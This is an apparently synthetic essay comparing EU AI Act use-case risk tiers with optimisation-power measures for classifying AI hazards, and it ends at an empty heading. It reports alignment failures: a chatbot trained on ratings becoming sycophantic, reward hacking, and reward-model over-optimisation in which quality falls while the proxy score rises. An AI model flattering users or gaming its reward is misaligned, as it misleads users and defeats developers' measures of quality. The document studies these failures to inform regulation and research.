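# Use-case risk tiers versus optimisation power as the basis for classifying AI hazards

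## What it means to classify an AI hazard

Classifying AI hazards means sorting AI systems by the harm they could do, so that lawmakers know which developers need to take precautions, and how many. The best-known scheme is the European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024. It sorts systems mostly by what people use them for, so software that ranks job applicants is in a stricter class than a spam filter, even if the two work in much the same way. A use-case tier is a class based on a system's intended purpose or field of use.

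Some researchers think purpose is the wrong basis for classifying AI hazards, or at least not a sufficient one. They worry about systems in any field that do damage by pursuing a badly chosen objective very effectively. They would rather classify a system by what it can do, how independently it acts, or how strongly it pushes the world towards its objective.

### Why regulators sort at all

A regulator has to classify AI systems unless it puts the same duties on all of them. Uniform duties would be wasteful, because testing, documentation and outside audits take money and staff, and most AI software poses too little risk to justify the expense. The European Commission puts the "vast majority" of AI systems now in use in the EU, such as video games and spam filters, in a class for which the AI Act has no rules. Legislators explained in *Recital 26* of the Act that the rules should fit the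 "intensity and scope of the risks that AI systems can generate".

A definition that covers harmless systems is legally vulnerable as well as wasteful. Under the EU's principle of proportionality, a measure may go no further than its aim requires. The legal scholar Jonas Schuett (2019) points out in *Defining the scope of AI regulations* that courts can strike down a law that breaks such a principle.

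Complying with the EU's AI Act is still burdensome, even though the Act sorts systems by risk. In *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the amendments known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, legislators conceded that late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities had made the compliance burden "heavier than expected". Every system placed in too high a class adds to that burden.

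### Hazard, harm and risk

Safety engineers distinguish between hazard, harm and risk, which people often use interchangeably in everyday speech. A pan of hot oil on a stove is a hazard, and a burnt hand is a harm. The risk depends on how likely the burn is and how bad it would be, so the same pan carries more risk when there are toddlers in the kitchen. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on how developers argue that an AI system is safe, uses the engineers' definitions, in which a hazard is a potential source of harm and risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. The AI Act's *Article 3*, as published by the European Commission, defines risk the same way but does not define hazard. The EU's 2023 regulation on product safety is closer to the engineers' usage because its definition of risk, reproduced in *Risk* by the EU's railway agency (ERA), names the hazard as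 the cause of the harm.

For classification, the useful sense of "hazard" is a property or situation that can cause harm. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) instead defines a hazard as an event or activity that could cause harm. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* defines an "AI hazard" as an event or circumstance in which a system could plausibly lead to injury, a rights violation or another listed harm, and it becomes an "AI incident" once harm follows. This definition works well enough for a monitor, since the OECD finds its cases in news stories. But a regulator who wants to act before a product goes on sale has no event to study yet, and has to work from properties such as what the system is for and how many people will use it.

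Nobody can directly observe how likely or severe a new system's harms will be, so every risk tier is a guess based on something easier to measure. In an invented example, a hiring tool assesses 5,000 applicants and wrongly rejects one in 50, while a video feed with 100 million users seriously harms one in 100,000. The hiring tool harms 100 people and the feed harms 1,000, although each applicant is 2,000 times as likely to be harmed as each viewer. Which system belongs in the higher class depends on how severe each harm is and whether the law should count the risk to each person or the total harm, and a label for the system's purpose doesn't settle either question.

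Lawmakers also have to choose which harms count. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, safety assurance deals with physical and environmental harm and "increasingly some psychological harm". Much of the argument about social media concerns psychological harm.

### Misuse, malfunction and alignment failure

Misuse is the simplest way for AI to do harm. The software does something harmful because its user wants it to, as when a student uploads a classmate's photo to an image generator and makes a fake nude.

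Bengio and colleagues define a malfunction as a system's failure to operate as its developer or user intended. For example, a car's camera malfunctions when it does not recognise a pedestrian.

In an alignment failure, harm arises because the system pursues an objective that differs from what its users, its developer or society want. This can happen even when the system performs its task very well. Developers can rarely write down what people care about in a form that software can maximise, so they train the system on a measurable substitute, called a proxy objective. Suppose a company wants a helpful chatbot and trains it on users' thumbs-up ratings. People enjoy praise, so the chatbot ends up calling a hopeless business plan brilliant. Researchers call this habit sycophancy. They call the underlying mistake goal misspecification, meaning that the objective is an imperfect proxy for the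 developer's goal.

The distinction between malfunction and alignment failure is unclear. Under the definition above, the flattery is a malfunction if the company wanted honest feedback, but not if it wanted people to keep coming back. Bengio and colleagues define misalignment as a conflict with human intentions, values or norms, but don't specify whether these are the developer's, the users', one community's or society's. A system can therefore fit its company's wishes perfectly and its users' wishes badly, and still pass a check that it works as designed.

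### What a rule can sort by

Schuett thinks a law should cover the systems with the features that cause the risk lawmakers want to reduce. He groups the causes of risk into technical approach, application and capability. He would not use the term "artificial intelligence" to define a law's scope, because every definition he examined is vague and includes many harmless programs.

The wider debate uses a slightly different set of features, of which purpose is the most familiar. The Act uses the term "intended purpose" for the use that a provider (roughly, the company that puts the system on the market) specifies in its instructions, sales material and technical documentation. Capability is what a model can do. Capability tiers classify models by test results or by an estimate based on training compute, the amount of calculation used to build the model.

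Optimisation power is how far a system pushes outcomes towards those that rank highly under its objective, compared with what would happen without the system. People often mention it together with autonomy, meaning how much a system does without a human decision at each step, but a system can have much of one and little of the other. A feed that reorders posts for millions of people may strongly influence what they read while taking only one kind of action.

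Reach is the number of people a system affects. Finally, a rule can sort by developer and put duties on a firm because of its size or spending. The EU already uses company size to a limited extent to reduce duties, and its 2026 amendments extend relief for small companies to somewhat larger ones.

Schuett graded his three kinds of cause against requirements he drew from EU and US law. A "yes" means that a definition based on that kind of cause meets the requirement.

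| Requirement | Technical approach | Application | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves out harmless systems | No | Yes | No |
| Takes in all the dangerous ones | No | No | No |
| Precise | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Understandable | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Easy to apply | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Survives technical change | Unknown | Debatable | Yes |

Of the criteria in Schuett's table, applications are best at excluding harmless systems, which favours use-case tiers. No criterion captures all the dangerous systems, because the risks rarely come from one feature alone. An industrial robot and a vending machine can both move physical objects, but only the robot is likely to injure someone. Schuett admits that grades like these are subjective. The table's "yes" for the precision of capabilities also relies on easy examples, such as whether a machine can handle objects. He doubts that anyone can define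 AI that matches people across a wide range of cognitive tasks clearly enough for a statute.

He comes closest to optimisation power when he discusses reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. He lists recommender systems among its uses. Its hazards include damage to things the reward leaves out and "reward hacking", the exploitation of loopholes in the reward. But he classifies reinforcement learning as a technical approach, and the same definition also covers game-playing programs. A regulator who knows the training method still does not know how strongly a particular system optimises or what it affects.

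His remedy is to combine features. For example, a law might cover facial recognition systems that are used for law enforcement and rely on supervised learning (learning from labelled examples). As he argues, requiring a system to meet every condition spares more harmless systems, but it cannot catch more dangerous ones, because each extra condition can only shrink the set of systems covered. To catch more, a law would have to cover systems that have either a risky purpose or a risky capability. The EU eventually adopted something like this, though not in its first draft.

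### Two test cases

A recommender chooses and orders the posts, videos or other items each user sees. Its proxy objective is often engagement, meaning measured activity such as clicks, likes, shares, comments and watch time.

General-purpose AI models, such as the large language models behind ChatGPT, can perform many distinct tasks, and developers can build them into many different systems. *Recital 97* of the EU AI Act, reproduced on ai-act-law.eu, distinguishes these models from AI systems. The relation is a bit like that of an engine to the vehicles it might power.

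An AI agent takes a series of actions towards a goal with limited human supervision. An agent asked to arrange a trip might compare flights, book one, pay for it and write to the hotel. Most current agents run on general-purpose models.

Recommenders and agents are useful test cases because they are hard to classify for opposite reasons. A recommender has a narrow task but, on a large platform, vast reach. Choosing the next video does not sound dangerous, and *Risk levels*, from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, lists personalised product suggestions among the applications that present no particular risks. That seems fair for a shop that suggests socks, but less obviously fair for a feed that fills several hours of a teenager's day, even though both do the same kind of task.

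An agent has no fixed domain. Schuett contrasts a virtual assistant that reminds people of birthdays with one that can buy products, and says the two have very different risk profiles. A single current agent can do both, so a regulator who classifies systems by purpose has to rely on the provider's description or wait to see how customers use the product.

### How the Act came to have two bases

The European Commission designed its 2021 proposal for the AI Act around applications. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *Pyramid of risks* (2021) lists the draft's four levels as unacceptable, high, limited, and low or minimal risk, with applications regulated "only as strictly necessary" at each level. A model with no particular application did not fit clearly into any of them.

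The Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, changed that during the negotiations. The Parliament's negotiating text, which the policy tracker Digital Policy Alert reproduces, added a definition of a "foundation model" as one trained on broad data at scale. The final law has a chapter on general-purpose AI models. Tristan Marcelin writes in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) briefing that the Act regulates systems according to the risks they pose and general-purpose models "according to their capabilities".

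The AI Act places its strictest duties for models on those with "systemic risk", meaning large-scale risk from the most capable general-purpose models. The EU's Digital Services Act uses the same phrase for society-wide risk from very large online platforms. Article 3 of the AI Act measures high-impact capabilities against the most advanced models of the day, so the threshold rises as those models improve. Its definition of systemic risk also mentions reach, but only for the most capable general-purpose models, so a narrow recommender with a billion users falls outside it.

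The capability basis came second but took effect before the main rules for high-risk uses. The EU AI Act's bans on the worst practices have applied since February 2025, and its chapter on general-purpose models since August 2025. The main high-risk rules have not started, so nobody can yet judge that tier by its results. After the 2026 amendments, the European Parliament gives start dates of December 2027 for the Act's list of sensitive uses and August 2028 for AI inside regulated products such as machinery.

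### Four tests for a classification

Whatever feature it sorts by, a good classification rule identifies dangerous cases, excludes harmless ones, works before harm occurs, and is hard to evade.

Schuett lists the first two as under-inclusiveness and over-inclusiveness, and reducing one tends to increase the other. A regulator can always miss fewer dangerous systems by lowering the threshold, but then more developers of harmless software have to pay for audits.

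The third resembles his requirement that officials can apply a definition with the information they usually have, but it also covers when that information becomes available. A stated purpose is available on the first day because the provider writes it down, while a feed's effects on its users may only appear after months of use at full scale.

Schuett's list does not include evasion, which matters a good deal when a lower tier saves a company money. A provider chooses the words that define its system's intended purpose. The European Union's 2026 amendments give those words more weight in deciding whether AI in a product has a safety function, which now depends on the purpose the provider determines. The amendments rely less on the provider's wording in a new ban on AI tools that make sexual images of people without consent. The ban covers tools intended to make such images, as well as tools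 that foreseeably and reproducibly make them and lack adequate safeguards, so calling the product a photo editor does not exempt it. This makes the ban's scope vaguer, since somebody has to decide what was foreseeable and which safeguards were adequate. A sharp threshold avoids that argument, but it also lets a developer stop just short of being covered.

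## How tiers based on use sort a system

The AI Act sorts systems through a series of legal tests, most of which providers apply to their own products. Software that screens CVs, for example, falls into the high-risk tier. A company might sell a program that reads 400 applications for a warehouse manager job, compares each with the job description, and shows the recruiter a ranked list.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) gives the most detailed advice on applying the tests. The Commission published it in May, more than three months after the Act's deadline. The draft may still change, and the guidelines are not binding because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. *Draft EU guidelines could classify more AI systems as high-risk, industry warns* (Borak, 2026) reports that business groups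 think the draft risks putting too many systems in the high-risk class. According to the compliance vendor Secure Privacy, the Commission plans to adopt a final version by the end of 2026, but it did not appear to have done so by early December.

### The definition and the bans

Article 3(1) limits the EU AI Act to AI systems, which infer from their inputs how to produce outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions. A screener that has learned from past hiring what a promising CV looks like fits this definition. Recital 12 excludes software that only carries out rules people wrote, such as a filter programmed to reject everyone without a forklift licence, even though the filter could turn away just as many good applicants. So even a law that sorts by use begins with a test of how the software works. Unfair rules written by hand remain a matter for discrimination law.

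Article 5 bans some practices outright. The European Commission counts nine, including social scoring, scraping the internet to build facial recognition databases, and emotion recognition in workplaces and schools. Ranking CVs is not on the list. If the vendor added a feature that read applicants' emotions from their faces during video interviews, the product could fall under the ban, and no safeguard would then make it legal to sell.

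The newest ban, which took effect on 2 December 2026, covers tools that make sexual images of people without their consent or child sexual abuse material. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) states that the ban should not stop providers from "developing the technical capabilities" to generate images.

### AI in regulated products

A system can enter the high-risk tier by two routes. The first, in Article 6(1), covers products that EU safety law already regulates, such as lifts, toys and medical devices. The AI must be such a product or a safety component of one, and the product must need an outside body's approval before sale. The CV screener is ordinary office software, so this route does not apply to it.

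The European Union's 2026 amendments narrowed the product route. AI that only improves things like convenience, efficiency or performance is not a safety component, but it still falls in the tier if its failure would endanger people's health and safety. A program that schedules lifts to save electricity therefore stays out unless a fault in it could, for example, open the doors between floors. Because this exception depends on what happens when the system fails, it limits how much a provider can gain by describing its product as a convenience.

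The amendments also moved machinery to a part of the Act where most of the high-risk requirements do not apply directly. Makers of industrial robots will mainly follow the EU's machinery regulation instead.

### The list of sensitive uses

The CV screener enters the tier by the other route, Annex III, which lists uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. A system in one of these areas qualifies by this route only if its intended purpose matches a specific use on the list, which is exhaustive.

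The employment entry covers AI for recruiting or selecting people, in particular for placing targeted job advertisements, filtering applications and evaluating candidates. The European Commission's first example of a high-risk hiring system is a tool similar to the screener. The Commission interprets "filtering" broadly, so a program that only writes competence profiles is also covered if those profiles affect who reaches the shortlist. Work outside ordinary jobs is included too, so a platform that ranks self-employed plumbers for householders is in the same class because the ranking affects who gets work.

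For this step, the Commission calls intended purpose the "only relevant determinant". The screener's accuracy and the number of people it assesses make no difference. Having a recruiter make the final choice does not matter at this stage either, because it does not change what the software is for. Human oversight is one of the duties imposed on high-risk systems, so a vendor cannot also use it to avoid that classification.

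### How officials read a system's purpose

The provider must declare a product's intended purpose before it goes on sale, and officials then read the provider's materials as a whole. If a provider's terms of service rule out recruitment but its website shows a manager sorting CVs, the European Commission would still count recruitment as an intended use. If a provider presents its software as suitable for almost anything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the Commission counts those uses as intended too. This matters a good deal for general-purpose chatbots.

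Reasonably foreseeable misuse covers uses outside the intended purpose that a provider could expect from ordinary human behaviour. For example, a company might sell a program for summarising documents and clearly rule out hiring in all its materials. If a shop manager pastes in 30 CVs anyway and asks for the best three, that misuse is foreseeable, but it does not put the program in the high-risk tier.

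The shop may end up with the duties instead, because under Article 25 anyone who changes a system's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes on the obligations of a provider. A shop is much less able to test a language model for bias than the company that sold it. The European Union's amendments require the original vendor to share documentation and known limitations and to provide technical access, but a vendor is exempt if it has clearly specified that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one. A vendor can therefore use the same sentence in its manual to keep its system out of the high-risk tier and to avoid having to help a customer who ignores that sentence.

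Once a system is in the high-risk tier, Article 9 requires its provider to assess and manage the risks of foreseeable misuse. The screener's vendor would have to consider, for example, that a recruiter might use its rankings to choose people for redundancy.

### Exceptions, and why profiling defeats them

Some systems on the Annex III list do very little. Article 6(3) lets a provider take its system out of the high-risk class if at least one of four conditions holds:

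- The system performs a narrow procedural task, such as detecting duplicate documents.
- It improves the result of work that a person has already finished, without materially changing that result.
- It looks for patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, and does not replace or influence the original human assessment without proper human review.
- It prepares material for an assessment, for instance by indexing files.

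Systems like these usually don't materially influence a decision. The CV screener does, because it evaluates each applicant and its list affects whom the recruiter considers. A version that only sorted degrees into standard categories could qualify as preparatory, but it would lose the exception if it gave each degree a score.

The screener also profiles people, which rules out the exception even when one of the four conditions holds. Profiling means automated processing of personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their health, interests or likely performance at work. Sorting people by age or height is not necessarily profiling, but predicting who would make a good warehouse manager is. This rule is reasonable because the exception is for software that leaves the judgement to people, and a profile is itself a judgement about someone.

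The European Commission's examples show how finely the rules divide a single field.

| Hiring tool | Class | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Ranks applicants for a recruiter | High-risk | Affects who gets an interview |
| Writes a job description from a recruiter's list of tasks and skills | Exempt | Narrow procedural task |
| Chooses the required skills itself, then writes the description | High-risk | Can affect who succeeds |
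| Checks bar membership against an official register | Exempt | Confirms a fact |
| Looks for bias in past hiring, using anonymised data | Exempt | Reviews finished decisions |
| Looks for unusual hiring decisions by evaluating recruiters' personal characteristics | High-risk | Profiles the recruiters |
| Helps an applicant rewrite a CV | Not on the list | The applicant controls it |

Before selling a system, an exempt provider must still record its assessment of why the exemption applies and register the system in an EU database, whereas the maker of a tool that is not on the list has to do neither. The European Union's amendments kept the registration requirement but shortened the entry, removing, among other items, the provider's summary of its grounds for claiming the exemption. The public can therefore see which condition a provider relies on, but not why it thinks the condition fits.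 Authorities can still demand the full assessment, reclassify the system and fine a provider that misclassified it to avoid the rules.

### What the high-risk class requires

The screener's provider has to manage risks, use suitable training data, keep logs, write technical documentation, allow for human oversight, and reach an appropriate level of accuracy and cybersecurity. For most Annex III uses, including hiring, the Act lets the provider check its own compliance without an outside auditor.

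Transparency duties under Article 50 depend on what a system does, regardless of its tier. Providers of chatbots must ensure that people know they are dealing with a machine, and providers of generative AI must mark its output as artificial. These duties do not apply to a screener that only shows rankings to a recruiter. If the vendor added a chatbot to interview applicants, it would have to ensure that applicants knew they were dealing with a machine.

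Separate rules protect the applicants. Under Article 26, an employer that uses a high-risk system to help make decisions about people must tell them. Article 86 gives someone a right to an explanation of the system's role if a decision based on it significantly harms them. An applicant rejected for a warehouse manager job could use that explanation to decide whether to bring a discrimination claim.

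### When the rules start

These duties were originally due to start in August 2026 for Annex III uses and August 2027 for AI in regulated products. EU amendments that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, respectively.

Companies want the technical standards before they build their compliance systems, because a provider that follows an official standard is legally presumed to comply. The European Parliament's research service notes that Europe's standards bodies missed deadlines for these standards in April and August 2025. They published one, on quality management, in October 2026 and were still working on the rest that month.

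The rules also exempt systems already on the market before the relevant start date unless their design changes significantly afterwards, although providers and users of systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A vendor that releases its CV screener in November 2027 could keep selling it to private employers without complying, as long as it doesn't change the design significantly. Companies update AI products often, so the exemption may not last long, but it gives firms a reason to release early.

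### How the Commission can add a use

To keep Annex III up to date, Article 112 requires the Commission to review the list every year, and Article 7 lets it add uses without a new law. Parliament or the Council can block an addition by objecting within three months.

A new use has to meet two conditions. It must belong to one of the eight existing areas, and its risk must be at least as great as that of the uses already on the list. To judge the risk, the Commission must consider:

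- the system's purpose, how widely people use it, and what data it processes;
- how autonomously it acts, and whether a person can override it;
- any harm or serious concern that people have already documented;
- how severe the harm could be and how many people it could affect;
- whether those people can opt out, how much power they have, and whether anyone can reverse the outcome;
- the benefits of the system, and the protection that other EU laws already provide.

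This list includes autonomy and reach, the features that critics of use-case tiers care about, but the Act uses them only to help decide whether a use belongs in Annex III. Once hiring is there, the same rules apply to a screener that 12 people encounter and one that rejects millions of applicants without human review.

The Commission can also remove a use that no longer poses a significant risk, as long as the general level of protection does not fall. It cannot create a ninth area, which would require an amendment by Parliament and the Council.

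### The case for sorting by use

The best argument for use-case tiers is that the same model can be harmless in one setting and harmful in another. The European Commission gives two examples that could easily run on the same language model, in which case a test of the model would give the same result for both. In one, a jobseeker enters her skills and the software ranks vacancies for her. The tool is not high-risk, since she controls it and can ignore its advice. In the other, an employment agency's software suggests vacancies to jobseekers and ranks candidates for its caseworkers, who have too many applications to read closely. That system is high-risk because a bad ranking can keep people from getting jobs without their knowing it.

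An article in Fortune (2026) argues that to predict an AI system's behaviour from tests before release, a regulator would have to anticipate every task, tool and setting, including tools that do not exist yet, which is "practically impossible". This is a reason not to rely on a model's test results alone. It also makes use-case tiers somewhat harder to apply, since a provider has to describe its product's use before sale. The article's solution is to keep evaluating systems in real use.

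Sorting by use also makes it easier to say who could be harmed and what they can do about it. The Commission included recruitment because hiring is the main way into the labour market and employers have much more power and information than applicants. A regulator can readily derive useful duties from these reasons, such as telling applicants about the software and testing it for discrimination. A regulator who knows only that a model is very capable has a much less clear idea of whom to notify or what to put right.

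Another argument is practical. *Don't Regulate AI Models. Regulate AI Use*, a February 2026 *IEEE Spectrum* article summarised by the news site AI-Radar, argues that people can copy a released model at almost no cost, so licences and limits on publishing models burden the companies that comply while others get around them. The article proposes classifying deployments by risk and increasing the duties accordingly. An employer that uses a model is easier to find than every downloaded copy of it. But the argument is weaker for models that companies keep on their own servers, because customers can use those without having a copy.

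The venture capital firm a16z wants the law to focus on people who misuse AI. It argues that if someone attacks a person with a hammer, the law punishes the attacker and does not regulate how companies make hammers. The firm has an interest in this conclusion because it invests in technology start-ups, which would save money if governments left AI development alone. It may still be right about ordinary fraud, where the criminal is easy to blame and existing law already applies. But the comparison depends heavily on the choice of tool. Governments regulate how companies make medicines and explosives because punishing someone afterwards is a poor substitute for preventing the harm.

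The firm's position also differs from the AI Act's, although both sort systems by use. The firm would hold people responsible when they break the law, while the Act puts duties on a hiring tool's provider before anyone is harmed. A use-case tier can therefore be quite demanding.

Supporters also claim that use-case tiers keep regulation proportionate, and the exemptions for interview schedulers and similar tools support this to some extent. But use-based rules can affect far more companies than rules for the most capable models, because thousands of firms could build a program that ranks CVs, while only a few can train the most advanced models. Hyperdimensional's newsletter essay *What GPT-4o illustrates about AI Regulation* argues that sorting by use sounds friendlier to business but often produces a much broader law. Use-case tiers may well be proportionate for each product and still cost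 the economy more in total.

### A US law built on use

The United States had use-based rules long before modern AI. Tech Policy Press offers the health privacy law HIPAA as a model. Congress passed it in 1996, before hospitals used algorithms widely. It still governs AI tools that handle patients' records because its duties depend on the data and on who holds it, so a hospital has to protect the same record whether it uses a spreadsheet or a neural network.

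HIPAA avoids some of the AI Act's difficulties because it has no definition of AI to argue about and does not require hospitals to work out which tier a program belongs to. It can be this simple partly because it deals with a much narrower problem. It protects patients' information but does not ensure that a diagnostic program gives the right diagnosis.

The law covers insurers, most healthcare providers and the contractors who handle data for them, but usually not a fitness or period-tracking app that people download for themselves, even if the app holds equally sensitive information. Data that was harmless to share in 1996 may be harmful now, and a law based on the setting does not automatically cover the same hazard when it appears in a new one.

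### Judgement in place of measurement

A serious objection to use-case tiers is that nobody measures a system's risk before classifying it. Legislators put recruitment on a list of risky uses, so a carefully tested tool for screening job applicants is in the same class as a badly biased one. The class is also the same whether the tool is used by a bakery or a multinational.

The exceptions work the same way. The European Commission accepts that a system may qualify for an exception "despite the fact that certain risks might remain". If the system meets one of the four conditions and does no profiling, there is no separate assessment of whether it is dangerous. A provider could therefore correctly classify a product as exempt while knowing that it causes harm.

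Defenders of the Act can reply that measurement would come too late. Developers need to know which rules apply before they build a product, but the best evidence about a hiring tool's errors comes from using it on real applicants. Developers would also find it hard to plan if a system's class changed with every new test result. On this view, the tier is a rough way to decide who must measure carefully. The hiring tool's vendor must then assess the tool's risks, test its accuracy and monitor it after sale.

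This reply is good for the uses on the list but much less convincing for others, because a provider outside the high-risk tier has none of those duties to measure. If a system in an unlisted field harms people, the evidence has to come from researchers, journalists or voluntary disclosure by the company. Even with strong evidence, the Commission could not add a use to Annex III if that use fell outside the eight areas.

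## What optimisation power is and when more of it does harm

A rule based on optimisation power would need a measure of how effectively a system pursues its objective. Researchers have proposed several, mostly for studying AI rather than regulating it.

### Counting the outcomes that are at least as good

The best-known measure comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008). Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, starts with all the possible outcomes and ranks them by the system's own preferences. He then asks what share of them are at least as good as the one the system reached. These shares quickly become tiny, so he takes a logarithm:

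optimisation power = −log₂(share of outcomes at least as good as the one reached)

The unit is the bit, and each extra bit halves the share.

Suppose a video app ranks 1,024 videos by predicted watch time. If it shows the top one, only one outcome in 1,024 is at least as good, which is 10 bits of optimisation power (2¹⁰ = 1,024). Showing the 32nd video would score 5 bits. An app that picked at random would still average about 1.4 bits, because it would sometimes pick a highly ranked video by chance, so a low score on one choice is weak evidence of optimisation.

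The app's score of 10 bits is based only on watch time, so it doesn't reflect whether the viewer was glad to have watched the video.

### Distance from a baseline

Experimenters who work with language models usually measure something else, namely how far a system's behaviour has moved from a baseline. A policy is the set of probabilities with which a system chooses among its possible actions or answers. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between a new policy and an old one is

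KL = sum over all answers of: new probability × ln(new probability ÷ old probability)

The divergence is zero if nothing has changed. With natural logarithms, its unit is the nat, which is about 1.44 bits. For an app that always shows the top video, compared with one that picks at random from 1,024, the divergence is ln 1,024, or 6.93 nats. This is again 10 bits, so the two measures agree here.

Best-of-n sampling is a common way to optimise a language model. The model writes n answers to the same question, a scoring program grades them, and the user sees only the highest-scoring answer. The standard formula for the divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n, which gives 5.93 nats, or about 8.6 bits, for n = 1,024. This is less than 10 bits because the best of 1,024 random answers is among the top 1/1,024 of what the model could write only about 63% of the time.

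Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* that this formula, which researchers had long treated as exact, is only an upper bound. Their counterexample is a model that can give just two answers, each with probability one half. Drawing more samples can at most make the model always give the better answer, so the divergence never exceeds ln 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit. The formula is nearly right when the model is unlikely to write the same answer twice, as with long pieces of text.

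KL divergence is convenient because an experimenter can often calculate it without knowing the system's objective. For the same reason, it includes changes unrelated to the objective. A model that starts opening every answer with a random proverb has moved away from its baseline without getting better at anything. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, found that reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n sampling to achieve similar results. They advise against using KL to compare the amount of optimisation between methods, which is a serious drawback for a regulator who has to compare products built in different ways.

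### How an incomplete objective does damage

Neither measure shows whether more optimisation is bad. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) presents a simple mathematical model of one way it can be. In the model, people value several attributes of the world and want more of each. Resources are limited, so past some point raising one attribute means lowering another. A designer gives a robot a proxy objective that covers only some of the attributes, and the robot keeps changing the world to raise the proxy.

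If this process settles, every attribute missing from the proxy ends up at its lowest possible level, simply because it uses resources. If a missing attribute were still above its minimum, the robot could reduce it slightly, use the freed resources to increase an attribute in the proxy, and score higher, so the process would not have settled.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate this with a recommender. Its designers value advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and total value is the sum of the four. Because attention is limited, the squares of the four can add up to at most 100. The proxy includes only revenue and engagement quality. The numbers below are invented but fit those limits, with zero as the lowest level.

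| Stage | Revenue | Engagement quality | Diversity | Well-being | Proxy score | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Partway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The proxy score rises throughout. Total value also rises at first, because the feed started with little revenue or engagement, but it later falls below its starting level. A company that evaluated the feed halfway would conclude that its proxy was working well.

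In a second theorem, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that the loss can be arbitrarily large if the missing attributes can fall far enough. The theorem needs strong assumptions: the robot must maximise its proxy, nobody may change the proxy along the way, and no attribute can rise or fall without limit while total value is maintained. The last condition fails if, for example, one unit of diversity can always be traded for one unit of revenue and people value the two equally. The robot could then trade away all the diversity without reducing total value.

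Real recommenders fit some of these assumptions better than others. Users' attention is limited, but a company can change its ranking objective when it sees a problem. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell found that, in theory, a designer who keeps updating the proxy can gain from the robot. The argument is therefore strongest for systems that optimise hard between corrections, or whose damage nobody is measuring.

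### Over-optimisation in experiments

Gao and colleagues tested the idea on language models in 2022. Companies often train a chatbot with a reward model, a second model that predicts which of two answers a person would prefer. The reward model is a proxy for the person. Measuring real quality would have taken an enormous number of human judgements, so Gao and colleagues replaced the people with a large reward model of 6 billion parameters. They called its score the "gold" reward. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they used most of the labels to train smaller reward models as proxies. They then optimised a language model against each proxy and tracked how the gold score changed.

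The gold score went up and then came down, while the proxy score kept climbing. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, these formulas fit the gold score R:

- best-of-n sampling: R = d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β ln d)

Roughly, α is how quickly quality improves at first, and β is how quickly the proxy's flaws reduce that gain. For best-of-n, quality peaks at d = α/2β and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. If α were 1 and β were 0.25, quality would peak at d = 2 (4 nats), equivalent to choosing the best of about 150 answers. The gain would be gone at d = 4 (16 nats), or the best of about 24 million. Between those points, more optimisation lowers quality, but the result is still better than with no optimisation.

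Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 samples, and it then accurately predicted the results for up to 60,000. Larger reward models had a smaller β, so they allowed more optimisation before quality fell. Quality probably falls because optimisation pushes a model towards answers unlike any the proxy has learned to judge. For instance, if longer answers were better in the training data, the proxy may keep rewarding length after extra words stop helping.

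Those were GPT-3 models, and the judge of quality was itself a model. Later experiments found the same pattern in other settings. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) shows that the formula for reinforcement learning also fits training methods that use no separate reward model. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) reports an example with rubrics, the checklists a grader uses to score answers. A model trained on medical questions improved on a different, harder set of health questions until about step 240, when its gold score peaked at 31.2%. By step 600 the gold score had dropped to around 28%, while the proxy score had risen to 72%. In science the gold score fell by 22 points from its peak, so the damage varies a lot between subjects.

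Gao and colleagues found that giving a proxy more preference data helped, but they had no clean formula for the effect. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) derives one. If people (or a gold model) compare M pairs of answers, and training may move the policy by at most K nats, the largest achievable gain grows roughly as √min(ln M, K). Once K is well above ln M, further optimisation no longer raises the achievable gain and may make the answers worse.

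Aouad and colleagues checked this with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, up to 300,000 comparisons and up to 8,192 answers per question. For their smallest proxy, √ln M explained 99.2% of the variation in peak quality and ln M explained 99.0%, so the experiment hardly distinguishes the two formulas. Under either one, extra data adds little to peak quality. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises √ln M by only about 40%.

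Retraining the reward model on fresh feedback also helps. Under the 2022 formula for reinforcement learning, k rounds of retraining add βd ln k to the final quality if α and β stay the same in each round. Going from one round to two therefore gains as much as going from two to four. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, likewise describes retraining as slowing over-optimisation with diminishing gains.

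Recent work shows that an imperfect proxy doesn't always produce a hump. A proxy that overrates every answer by exactly five points still ranks them perfectly, so selecting on it does no harm. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) cites a 2025 analysis in which Khalaf and colleagues found four possible patterns: steady improvement, a rise and then a fall, immediate decline, and a decline followed by improvement. To predict which one will occur, you have to know how the proxy's errors relate to the behaviour that optimisation favours.

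### When harder selection still helps

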